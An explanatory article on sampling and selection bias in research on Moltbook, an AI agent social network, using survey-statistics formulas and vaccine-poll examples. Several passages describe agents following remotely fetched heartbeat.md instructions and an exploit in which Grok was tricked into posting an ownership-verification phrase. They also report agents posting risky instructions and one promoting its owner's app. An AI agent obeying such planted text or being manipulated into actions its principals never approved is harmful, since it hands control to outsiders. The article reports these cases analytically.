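# Sampling Bias in Observational Studies of AI Agent Social Platforms

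## What are AI agent social platforms, and what do researchers hope to learn from them?

AI agent social platforms are websites where AI agents post, comment and vote. An AI agent is a language model run by software that lets it act repeatedly, for example by reading a site and posting to it, without a human writing each step. The best-known platform is Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents have since published more than four million posts there, which humans can read freely. In dozens of studies, researchers have used these posts to draw conclusions about how AI agents behave.

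Sampling bias is a problem for all of these studies. It arises when the posts that a researcher or newspaper reader sees differ systematically from the posts, agents or situations they draw conclusions about. On Moltbook this can happen in many ways, most of which result from how agents get to the site and what they do there.

### How an agent comes to post on Moltbook

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. An agent's owner is the person who installs OpenClaw on their own machine, connects it to a language model and writes the agent's configuration. The owner can prompt the agent at any time through a messaging app such as Signal or Discord. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) divides the software into three parts. A gateway keeps the connections open and runs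 the agent's tools. Skills are text files that each explain a capability to the model. The heartbeat wakes the agent on a schedule to work through a checklist.

Agents join Moltbook by means of a skill. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the procedure in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, written on the site's third day. The owner decides whether the agent will join, and starts the process by sending it one line of text with the address of a file, skill.md, and an instruction to follow it. The file contains commands for registering an account, reading and writing posts, commenting, and creating new communities. The agent registers and sends a link back to its owner, who confirms ownership with a public post on X.

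The same file contains an entry for the agent to copy into its heartbeat checklist. At launch, the entry was an instruction to fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follow it if at least four hours had passed since the last visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues quote a version with a 30-minute interval. These two files and rules.md, which Moltbook added later, are the site's instruction files. Because agents download heartbeat.md again at each visit, Moltbook's operators can change what thousands of agents do by editing that file.

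A visit starts when the timer goes off on the owner's machine and OpenClaw sends the model a standing prompt. The default prompt in OpenClaw's documentation instructs the model to read the checklist, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. When the model reaches the checklist's Moltbook entry, it fetches heartbeat.md and follows the steps in that file. It reads the feed, may comment, vote or write a post, and then does nothing more on the site until the timer goes off again.

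Owners can change nearly every part of this. The documentation lists settings for the interval (30 minutes by default, an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login), the hours of the day in which the agent wakes, and whether each wake-up starts without the earlier conversation. It also recommends using a cheaper model for heartbeats to save money. An owner who takes that advice may have one model handling chat requests and a weaker one posting on Moltbook, both under the same agent's name. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how owners can also give the agent a personality in a file called SOUL.md. Owners can also ignore the schedule and order the agent to post something immediately. The results look alike on the site, which does not show a post's provenance, meaning who or what produced it (the agent unprompted, the agent on its owner's order, a script, or a human directly).

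### The site and its short history

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes a site that works like Reddit. An agent posts in a submolt, a topic community like a subreddit, and other agents vote the post up or down and comment on it. Comments can reply to other comments, so each discussion forms a tree. Agents can also subscribe to submolts and follow one another. Each new agent starts with five default submolts, and one of these, "general", received 67.9% of all posts in the first 12 days, according to *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026). Visitors find posts through three public feeds named Top, New and Discussed.

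The site also has a public API, an interface for programs, which researchers use to crawl the site, or collect its content automatically. De Marzo and colleagues' crawler repeatedly requested the newest posts and then fetched each one with its comments. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) poll the API continuously and publish what they collect as a growing dataset. This easy access is much of the reason the literature appeared so quickly. Li's paper, with 226,938 posts, is dated 15 days after the launch.

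The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht started Moltbook, and on 30 January its front page showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. The technology news site 404 Media then reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of the site's agents and post as them. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli, of the security company Wiz, had also been able to edit existing posts. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million accounts then registered. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours around 1 February. When it came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's token, the credential an agent uses to log in, and Li notes that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. A dataset that spans those days therefore covers two somewhat different populations, because the second excludes agents whose owners did not reconnect them.

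In March 2026, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). By 6 October, De Marzo and colleagues had collected 4,189,979 posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents in 33,324 submolts. By then, agents were adding roughly 10,000 posts a day, far fewer than in the first weeks.

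Chirper.ai, a site modelled on X that opened in April 2023, was a predecessor of Moltbook. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), a person wrote a short self-description for an account and then watched as ChatGPT, following the site's prompt rules, decided what the account did. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. Chirper.ai was in one respect easier to study than Moltbook, because the company ran all the agents itself and gave them the same menu of actions, and Hashemi and Macy had the text that started each agent off. The 4,805 agents without such text served as a comparison group. On Moltbook, the models, settings and personality files differ from owner to owner, and a crawl of the site does not collect them.

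### What studies have tried to infer

Before Moltbook, much of the evidence on how language models behave in groups came from simulations. Brach and colleagues count a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, with 25 agents in a simulated town, among Moltbook's closest forerunners. In such simulations, the experimenters write the agents' goals and build their surroundings. Moltbook has thousands of times as many agents as the 2023 experiment, and their owners set them up for their own purposes.

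In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that some behaviour, such as herding, collusion between sellers and cascades of misinformation, may appear only when many agents interact. Tests of one agent at a time would miss it, so they want researchers to study populations of agents in their own right. They think the knowledge would have practical uses, such as auditing whole groups of agents that might coordinate to get around a safety filter.

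Much of the work on Moltbook so far concerns group behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues compared the site with Reddit and found that comments concentrate on a few posts in a broadly similar way. On Reddit, however, upvotes grow about in proportion to the number of comments, while on Moltbook they grow as that number to the power 0.79, so a discussion with twice as many comments gets about 1.7 times the upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how often agents answer one another and found a reciprocity of 3.3%, against 22–60% on human platforms. De Marzo and colleagues stress the likeness to human communities, while Zerhoudi and colleagues deny that Moltbook functions as one, but their measurements do not conflict, because comments can concentrate on a few posts whether or not anyone writes back.

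Brach and colleagues used a statistical model to sort agents' posts by topic. They found four broad groups among the most prominent topics: cryptocurrency and finance, the agents' identity and memory, philosophy and religion, and how the platform is run.

The most far-reaching inferences concern what agents are disposed to do. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied how agents react when other agents post instructions that could be risky to follow. About 18% of the 39,026 posts they examined contained language urging some action. Toxic replies were rare, and Manik and Wang saw evidence that the agents regulate one another. Their data came from the Observatory Archive, which records the site without posting to it. They write that this ensures that "observed interactions reflect native agent behavior rather than responses to experimental interventions." Passive recording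 does rule out interference by the researchers, but it does not follow that the behavior is native, because Moltbook's instruction files and the owners' orders influence an agent whether or not anyone is recording.

### Dispositions, corpora and populations

A disposition is how likely an agent is to behave in a certain way across a stated range of circumstances. An untouched glass is fragile because it would break if it fell. Similarly, an agent may be disposed to warn others about dangerous instructions even in a week when it sees none. To claim that an agent has such a disposition, researchers have to say which circumstances the claim covers and have some evidence of what the agent does in them. A count of warnings on Moltbook shows only how often agents gave warnings in the circumstances that arose there.

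Moltbook's posts form a naturalistic corpus, a body of text produced in ordinary use rather than in an experiment. They appeal to researchers because no experimenter designed the situation to bring out a particular result. But no one held conditions constant either, and researchers have no log of the prompt behind each post, which makes the posts hard to interpret.

The target population is the set of agents, posts or situations that a conclusion is meant to be about. On Moltbook, the choice of target population greatly affects the results. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), 62.8% of the 2.19 million posts in a 61-day dataset are commands for minting crypto tokens and contain no conversation. A subject that fills 10% of the conversational posts therefore fills less than 4% of all posts. Results also change when researchers count agents instead of posts. In Brach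 and colleagues' data, the most prolific agents wrote up to about 5,000 posts each in 12 days, while most wrote fewer than ten, so an average over posts mainly describes the prolific few. A conclusion about AI agents in general has a far larger target population, most of which has never been on Moltbook.

Selection bias is error that arises when an item's chance of being observed depends on what is being measured. Suppose that one post in a hundred expresses hostility to humans, and that people are twenty times as likely to share such a post as any other. About one in six shared posts will then be hostile, even though no agent has become more hostile and no post is fake.

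### The chain of filters

Six filters stand between an agent's disposition and a reader's impression of it. The table lists them in order, starting with the one nearest the reader.

| Filter | What happens | What it does to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human sharing | People pass on a few posts as screenshots, links and news stories | Selects among existing posts |
| Votes and feeds | The site puts some posts where many will see them and buries others | Selects among existing posts, and changes what agents write next |
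| The crawl | A program collects some of the site's posts and comments and misses others | Selects among existing posts |
| Staying and leaving | Some agents post for months, others stop within days | Selects among agents |
| Platform instructions | Moltbook's files set out what agents should do on a visit, and how often | Changes what agents write |
| Owners | Humans configure agents, prompt them, or post in their name | Changes what agents write |

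The last column matters because the remedies differ. When a filter selects among existing posts, a more complete crawl can recover the missing ones. Weighting can also correct the result if a researcher knows how likely each kind of post was to get through. Neither method helps when instructions or owners influence what agents write. The post that an agent would have written under a different heartbeat.md does not exist, so no crawl can find it. If owners had ordered half of the hostile posts in the example above, a perfect archive would still show one hostile post in a hundred, which is the true rate for the site but twice the rate at which agents write such posts unprompted. To learn about the unprompted rate, a researcher needs either the provenance of each post or a change in circumstances that allows behaviour to be compared before and after.

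Two of the filters do not belong entirely to either side. Votes and feeds select what human readers see, but agents also read the feed just before they write, so highly ranked posts become part of the material for later ones. Agents that leave cause survivorship bias, the form of selection bias that comes from seeing only the agents or posts that remained. Their earlier posts may still be in the archive, but researchers cannot recover what they would have written later, just as they cannot recover what an agent would have written under different instructions.

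Whether the owners' influence counts as an error depends on the target population. Owners and instruction files are part of what a study of Moltbook's content measures, but they bias a study of what a language model is disposed to do when left alone. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction using trading algorithms, which interact in huge numbers on financial exchanges, each trading for its firm's profit under common rules. Because the algorithms only carry out strategies that people programmed, Lee and colleagues regard the exchange as a society of the firms.

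## Why can millions of posts still give the wrong answer?

Researchers now study very large collections of Moltbook posts. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares the site with Reddit, uses 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments from Moltbook's first six months. A collection this large nearly eliminates the risk that the posts are unusual by chance. It does not reduce selection bias, because collecting more posts in the same way brings in the same kinds of post in the same proportions. Statisticians have formulas for the size of the resulting error, and these apply to every filter that selects among existing posts or agents.

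### How large the bias is

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average of some quantity over all the posts on a site. Let Y be the value of that quantity for one post. For a yes/no trait, such as whether the post is hostile to humans, Y is 1 if the post has the trait and 0 if it does not, and the average of Y is the share of posts with the trait. Let π be the probability that the post gets through to the researcher. The average among the posts that get through will then differ from the true average by approximately

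bias = Cov(Y, π) / E[π]

E[π] is the average of π over all posts, and also the share of posts the researcher can expect to see. Cov(Y, π) is the covariance of Y and π, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if posts with a high Y tend to have a high chance of being seen, negative if they tend to have a low chance, and zero if Y and π are uncorrelated.

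The formula holds because each post contributes to the observed average in proportion to its π. The observed average is therefore about E[πY] / E[π]. Subtracting the true average, E[Y], leaves the covariance of π and Y divided by E[π].

Li found anti-human content in 0.43% of posts before the shutdown around 1 February, or 430 out of every 100,000. This example assumes that people are 50 times as likely to see such a post as any other, a figure invented for illustration. If one in a thousand of the other 99,570 posts reaches a reader, the reader sees about 100 of them. Anti-human posts reach the reader at a rate of 50 in a thousand, which adds 21 or 22. About 18% of the roughly 121 posts the reader sees are therefore anti-human. The formula gives the same result. The covariance is 0.00021 and E[π] is 0.00121, so the bias is 17.3 percentage points on top of the true 0.43%.

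The one-in-a-thousand rate does not affect this result. If ten times as many posts of both kinds got through, the reader would see 1,210 posts, and 18% of them would still be anti-human. The larger sample would only let the reader feel more certain of that figure. By the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, 100 posts selected in this way give 18% plus or minus 7.5 points, and 10,000 give 18% plus or minus 0.75 points, both far above 0.43%.

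Survey researchers know this problem from online questionnaires that anyone can fill in. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) discusses a Dutch questionnaire that about 170,000 people, or 1.3% of Dutch adults, completed in six weeks of 2006. In the worst case, its bias could be 13 times as large as in an ordinary survey by Statistics Netherlands, which invites a random sample of people and gets answers from about 70% of them. The worst case assumes that people's answers and their chances of taking part are perfectly correlated. Actual errors are smaller but can still matter. Before the Dutch election of the same year, three polls of web panels missed the parties' seat numbers by 1.3 to 2 seats on average, while a face-to-face survey of a random sample missed by 0.36.

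Self-selection also leaves a poll open to campaigns. Bethlehem gives the example of a 2005 Dutch book prize for which more than 90,000 people voted online. A new Bible translation that was not among the nominees won with 72% of the vote because Bible societies and Christian media had campaigned for it.

### What a large dataset is worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, started from a practical question: is a random survey of 5% of a population better or worse than records that happen to cover 80% of it? To answer it, Meng split the error of an average into three factors:

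error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of a site's posts that the dataset contains, or n/N if it has n of the N posts. The standard deviation σ measures how much Y varies across all N posts. The marker R equals 1 for posts in the dataset and 0 for the rest, and ρ is the correlation between R and Y. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation and uses it to measure data quality. The term with f measures data quantity, and σ measures the difficulty of the problem, since an average is easy to estimate if all posts are nearly alike.

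This is the earlier formula with R in place of π. Once a crawl is over, each post is either in the dataset or not, so the actual outcome replaces the probability of inclusion and the approximation becomes exact. The number of posts collected, n, appears only as a fraction of the total, N. A dataset of three million posts may therefore be nearly complete or badly incomplete, depending on how many posts there were to collect.

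Meng then asks how large a random sample would have to be to give an equally accurate answer. The squared error of the dataset is ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ², and the expected squared error of a small random sample is σ² divided by its size. Setting them equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

If a dataset contains half of all posts and the correlation is 0.05, the first part is 1 and the second is 400. An estimate from the dataset is then as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400 posts, whether the dataset holds ten thousand posts or ten million.

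Even a correlation as small as 0.05 between having a trait and being captured by the crawl can bias an estimate. If half of all posts have the trait, this correlation means that the crawl captured 52.5% of the posts with the trait and 47.5% of those without it. The researcher would then report that 52.5% of posts have the trait when the truth is 50%. This error of 2.5 points is about as large as the typical error from a random sample of 400 posts.

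*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 370,737 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days, reported as 51.7% of the posts then on the site. If the correlation between a trait and inclusion in the dataset were 0.05, the dataset would estimate that trait's average about as accurately as a random sample of 430 posts. Nobody knows the actual correlations, which may be much smaller and will differ from trait to trait.

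A correlation of 0.05 is large for a rare trait. For a theme that makes up 0.43% of posts, it would mean that the crawl caught about 90% of the posts on that theme and just over half of the others. Even if the crawl had caught every post on the theme, the theme would make up only 0.83% of the dataset. A crawl that covers half the site can therefore exaggerate a rare theme by at most a factor of about two. Human sharing has no such limit, because people share only a tiny fraction of posts. In the worked case, the theme was about forty times as common among shared posts as on the site.

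High coverage is therefore valuable. Meng concludes that records covering 80% of the American electorate would probably deserve more trust than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate, but is not confident that this holds at 50% coverage. Small random samples are poor at measuring rare traits, since 400 random posts would contain only about two on the 0.43% theme. To measure such a theme, a researcher needs either a much larger random sample or a nearly complete archive.

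A biased dataset becomes more misleading as a site grows, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox. If f and ρ stay the same, so does the error, but the margin of error that a researcher calculates from n shrinks. Measured in standard errors, the actual error is ρ × √(N − 1). With ρ = 0.05, the error is 42 standard errors for a site with 717,541 posts and 90 for one with 3.25 million. Most researchers would not attribute an error of more than two standard errors to chance.

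Elections are a good way to check this because the vote count eventually shows the right answer. From a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and responding. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. A small difference in response rates, such as 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else, is enough to produce this correlation. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 2024. The poll's error for Trump stayed within two standard errors in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard errors in California and Texas, which had some of the largest samples.

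A researcher cannot calculate ρ from the dataset alone. Every post in it has R = 1, so R does not vary and cannot be correlated with Y. To find ρ, the researcher needs either the true average from an outside source, such as an election result, or a more complete archive of the same site.

### The vaccine surveys

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign in the United States allowed an unusually clear test of survey accuracy, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted doses while several surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

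| Survey | Typical size | Responses, January to May 2021 | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 4,525,633 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 606,615 | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 11,421 | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey came closest, and its 95% margins included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's margins were too narrow to see on a chart. Yet in April 2021 its effective sample size was below 10. This is plausible because a random sample of nine people has a standard error of about 17 points when half the population is vaccinated, which is similar to Delphi–Facebook's error. The CDC's count was also imperfect, but allowing for a 5% error in it still leaves Delphi–Facebook 14 to 20 points too high.

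The surveys differed in how they found people. Delphi–Facebook invited active Facebook users. The Census Bureau could invite only households for which it had a mobile number or an email address, about 81% of those on its list. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

All three teams weighted their survey responses to count people from under-represented groups more heavily. Delphi–Facebook did not weight by education, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. But the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Something else must have made vaccinated people more likely to respond, and Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship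 may be one factor.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), by researchers behind the Facebook survey, objects to an early version of this analysis. It points out that the data defect correlation absorbs every kind of error, including errors unrelated to who responds, and doesn't show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends, which was one of the researchers' aims. Bradley and colleagues' published results partly answer the second objection. The errors grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the CDC's in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) but fairly well in May (0.78), so some comparisons were usable by then.

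Meng's formula measures selection only if the recorded values of Y are right. In studies of Moltbook posts, Y usually comes from a keyword list or a language model that labels them. If a keyword list wrongly flags 1% of ordinary posts, a theme that fills 0.43% of the site will seem to fill about 1.4%, even in a complete archive. This error comes from the labeling, so a better crawl would not fix it.

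The later paper *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar contrast in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated first-dose vaccination by 37% on average, and one with a median of 2,700 by 14%. Together, the surveys show that a correlation too small to notice can make an estimate based on millions of answers badly wrong, but they don't show how large ρ is on Moltbook. People decide whether to answer a survey, whereas a crawler takes whatever the site's API returns, and the reasons it misses a post may have little to do with the post's content.

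### How selection creates false patterns

Selection can also make two unrelated traits look related. A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence. Collider bias is the distortion that comes from looking only at cases with a certain value of the collider. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school that selects pupils for academic and sporting ability. The two abilities are almost uncorrelated among children in general but strongly correlated among the school's pupils, because a pupil who is bad at sport probably got in by being good at schoolwork.

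On Moltbook, popularity can be a collider. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 posts, of which 10% are strange and 10% are useful, with no connection between the two. Posts of either kind are more likely than ordinary ones to become popular.

| Kind of post | Number of posts | Chance of becoming popular | Popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange and useful | 100 | 19% | 19 |
| Strange only | 900 | 10% | 90 |
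| Useful only | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

Among all posts, 10% of the strange ones are useful, the same share as for the others. Among popular posts, only 19 of the 109 strange ones are useful (17%), compared with 90 of the 171 others (53%). This gap comes entirely from how posts become popular, but someone who read only the popular posts might conclude that agents which write strange things have little practical help to offer.

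The strength and direction of the false pattern depend on how the two traits together affect popularity. In the table, either trait alone makes popularity ten times as likely. If both together made it a hundred times as likely, all 100 strange and useful posts would become popular, and 53% of popular posts would be useful whether they were strange or not. Griffith and colleagues note that the false association disappears when the effects multiply exactly. It is negative if the combined effect is smaller than that, as in the table, and positive if it is larger.

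In a British app where people reported COVID-19 symptoms, users who took ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, were twice as likely to report an infection. But among users who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective. An analysis of the app data found that selective participation alone could explain the association.

Some Moltbook researchers choose their posts by engagement. To keep labelling manageable, *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) starts from a release of 290,251 posts and samples only those with 5 to 150 comments, from 15 submolts with a lot of discussion. The paper warns that its estimates describe active threads, not how common something is on the whole platform. Sampling this way may also make two features of a post look related when they are unrelated across the site, if both attract comments.

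Keeping all the posts does not necessarily avoid the problem. A researcher with a complete archive who adjusts for upvotes in a regression is in effect comparing equally popular posts, which can create the same false association. It can be hard to know beforehand whether a variable is a cause or a consequence of the two traits under study. Griffith and colleagues therefore advise being about as cautious with collider bias as with confounding, the distortion that arises when a third factor influences both traits.

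### When selection does no harm

The average of a trait across collected posts is accurate, apart from chance, if a post's probability of being collected is unrelated to that trait. Random network failures, for example, shrink a crawler's dataset without biasing it. Bias has to be judged separately for each trait. A crawler that fails mostly when the site is busiest may measure average post length correctly but still undercount the accounts that post in rapid bursts.

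Weighting can correct a biased sample if, within each group, whether a post is collected is unrelated to what is being measured. Suppose a crawl misses more posts from small submolts than from large ones, but misses them at random within each submolt. Then the average for each submolt is unbiased, and a researcher who knows how many posts each one has can correct the overall average by weighting. This method failed in the Census survey because its groups did not capture whatever set respondents apart.

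Comparisons over time can also be accurate despite selection. If posts with a theme are 50 times as likely to be seen as posts without it, the theme's odds (the number of posts with it divided by the number without it) are 50 times as high among the posts people see as on the whole site. If that factor is 50 in both January and June, and the odds on the site fall by half, the odds among the posts people see also fall by half. The sample then overstates the odds in both months but gives the correct proportional change. This depends on the factor staying the same, and in the two large vaccine surveys the data defect correlation grew over the months.

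Selection is not a problem when the selected posts are the target population. A study of what newspaper readers learned about Moltbook should look at the posts that newspapers printed. A researcher also doesn't need a representative sample to show that something has happened at least once. One authentic post in which an agent warns others about a malicious skill is enough to show that such a warning has occurred, however the researcher found it. It may still be unclear whether the agent or its owner came up with the warning.

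## How did a few screenshots come to stand for the whole platform?

In Moltbook's first week, many people knew the site only from screenshots on X and news stories about them. The screenshots showed agents reflecting on their own consciousness, founding a lobster religion, proposing a private language and denouncing humanity. On 3 February, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) summed up the week as agents "apparently inventing religions, writing manifestos against humanity". Most of these themes were rare on the site, and some of the best-known posts came from accounts whose owners had something to sell.

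### The first week

Li searched for the earliest post or comment on each theme. The first about consciousness appeared on launch day, 28 January, and discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The next evening, an agent announced that "The Church of Molt is open" and that 63 seats for prophets remained. The church's religion became known as Crustafarianism. The first anti-human post appeared at 01:01 UTC on 30 January.

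Moltbook was still tiny at that point. For *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the site's posts up to the end of January. They counted 429 at the start of 30 January and 44,411 two days later, so about 99% of the posts they collected are newer than the first posts on these three themes. Many of the owners who joined that weekend could already have seen the screenshots and asked their agents for similar posts.

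Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the agents' behaviour "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently", where "takeoff" means runaway growth in AI capabilities. According to the Daily Dot, Elon Musk wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity", referring to the predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

A New York Post headline, quoted by Reason (2026), read "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall". The headline of Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* described a social network threatening a "total purge" of humanity, though it added that some experts suspected a hoax. Both headlines attributed what a few accounts had posted to the bots in general or to the whole network.

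Karpathy soon partly retreated. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), an article for The Verge, quotes a later post in which he called much of the activity "garbage" and said a lot of it was "explicitly prompted". He still thought a network of so many capable agents was unprecedented. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, described the site as "mostly roleplaying by people & agents" but warned that independent agents might one day coordinate in dangerous ways.

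Some people also had money at stake. According to Li, a cryptocurrency linked to the excitement rose by 1,800%, and Karpathy thought many fake posts were meant to earn their authors a share of advertising revenue. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who had tested Moltbook's security, told Field that people were playing on fears of a robot takeover.

### What people found when they traced the posts

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and concluded that the post shown in the third did not exist.

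In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar connection. Eudaemon_0, a prominent agent, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and recommended an app that its owner had created. Alexander thought this was "excessive AI loyalty, maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering".

These cases involve different faults, which need different checks. A fabricated screenshot shows a post that was never on the site. A researcher can look for the post in an archive, but its absence does not prove fabrication, because someone may have removed it before the archive's crawler arrived. *Reason* therefore wrote only that Stewart's third post "may have never existed".

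Other posts do exist on the site, but a human ordered or wrote them. The Daily Dot describes an X user who published screenshots of himself directing his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". O'Reilly tricked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, into posting the phrase that Moltbook used to confirm ownership, which gave him control of a verified Grok account on Moltbook. Finding such a post in an archive does not show who ordered or wrote it.

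Stewart's two marketing cases probably belong in this group, but the evidence is circumstantial. An agent that regularly works on a messaging app has plenty of material about messaging in its context, and might recommend the app without being told to. The owner's commercial interest is a reason for suspicion, but only a record of the prompts would show whether the owner asked for the recommendations.

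A post can also be real and unprompted but atypical. To detect this, someone has to count how many other posts are like it, because tracing the post won't reveal it. Some posts may have both faults, such as an anti-human manifesto that was written to order and is unlike nearly everything else on the site.

The debunking was itself selective. Stewart had checked three posts, all on one subject, and said nothing about how the religion or consciousness posts began, but he introduced his findings with "A lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". 9to5Mac then reported that he had looked into the more widely cited posts and "found that they were fake", although for two of the three he had found only a link to someone's business. By March, The Next Web was reporting in *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* that humans had staged the secret-language post by exploiting the site's security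 flaws, which Stewart's check had not shown.

Viral posts are also a poor sample for estimating how much of Moltbook humans write. An owner who wants attention will try to produce something shareable, so human-written posts are probably more common among viral screenshots than on the rest of the site. Li's evidence from posting times also points to human involvement in most of the viral themes, but for the same reason those themes are a poor guide to ordinary posts.

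### An openly personal selection

Alexander wrote *Best Of Moltbook* for Astral Codex Ten within days of Moltbook's launch, and it was one of the most careful early accounts. He introduced its screenshots as "my favorite Moltbook posts", so readers knew how he had chosen them.

He began with the most upvoted post at the time, an account of a routine coding task that an agent had handled well. Other agents called it "Brilliant" and "solid work". The second most upvoted post was a complaint in Chinese about context compression, in which an agent's software shortens its record of earlier work to save space. The agent wrote that it was embarrassed by its forgetfulness and had once registered a second Moltbook account because it had forgotten the first.

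The rest of the list is stranger. One agent reflected on being moved to a different language model, another had adopted an error as a pet, and a third had written a manifesto for a "Claw Republic". Alexander preferred these, as most readers would, to the much duller coding post that the agents had voted to the top.

Alexander also tested whether agents write this way by asking his own agent to take part, and its comments resembled the others on the site. There were too many comments, arriving too fast, for humans to have written them all. He thought owners' prompts probably ranged from "Post about whatever you want" to complete texts for the agent to copy, and warned that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated".

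A few days later he searched X for the prompts that owners had used. He found three, and a fourth in a post where an agent discussed its prompt instead of following it. Most were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". He judged the site "not too real yet", but noted that four is a small number and that owners who admit to their prompts may differ from those who don't.

In that second article, Alexander often treated dullness as a sign of authenticity. When some agents responded feebly to spam, he judged the replies "sufficiently bad and vague" to be real, but he suspected a human behind a more pointed one. This is a guess, since people and models can each write both kinds of reply. If it is roughly right, a list of the best posts will contain more human writing than a random sample, even if its author compiles it honestly.

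### What the full crawls contain

The table compares the themes that spread with the most common kinds of post. Li searched for keywords in posts made before the shutdown around 1 February. Jiang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to assign one category to each of 44,376 posts made before 1 February.

| Theme or kind of post | Share of posts | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 10.2% | Li |
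| Secret language | 0.75% | Li |
| Crustafarianism | 0.51% | Li |
| Hostility to humans | 0.43% | Li |
| Greetings and casual chat | 32.4% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Opinions on philosophy, power or aesthetics | 20.3% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Technology | 11.8% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Agents' identity, memory and consciousness | 11.1% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Promotion of projects | 10.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
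| Tokens, trading and other economic topics | 9.0% | Jiang and colleagues |

The screenshots were misleading about three of the four themes. Secret languages, the lobster religion and hostility to humans together account for at most 1.7% of posts. But Moltbook agents do often write about consciousness, whatever the reason. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grouped the titles of about 106,000 English posts by topic and found that identity and consciousness was one of six main themes.

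The figure for hostility depends heavily on the definition. Jiang and colleagues rated 73% of posts as safe and 6.7% as manipulative, a class that includes anti-human rhetoric but also flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Hostile posts may therefore be several times as common as Li found using keywords. The rate also varied greatly by hour. At 16:00 UTC on 31 January, two-thirds of new posts counted as harmful, and anyone collecting screenshots then would have seen a much nastier site than usual.

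Brach and colleagues found anger to be the leading emotion in only 63 of about 232,000 posts, so Moltbook seldom sounded like an angry human forum. Hostility may have been more common than anger, because a manifesto against humanity can be written in a calm tone.

Much of the site was repetitive. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) grouped similar posts automatically, and the largest group was Chinese-language posts about AI agents and identity, many of them greetings. Three of the ten largest groups were commands for minting crypto tokens. Another centred on a single persona, whose title "Help my dream come true - uwu queen" appeared 413 times in the dataset. The religious posts formed several smaller groups outside the top ten.

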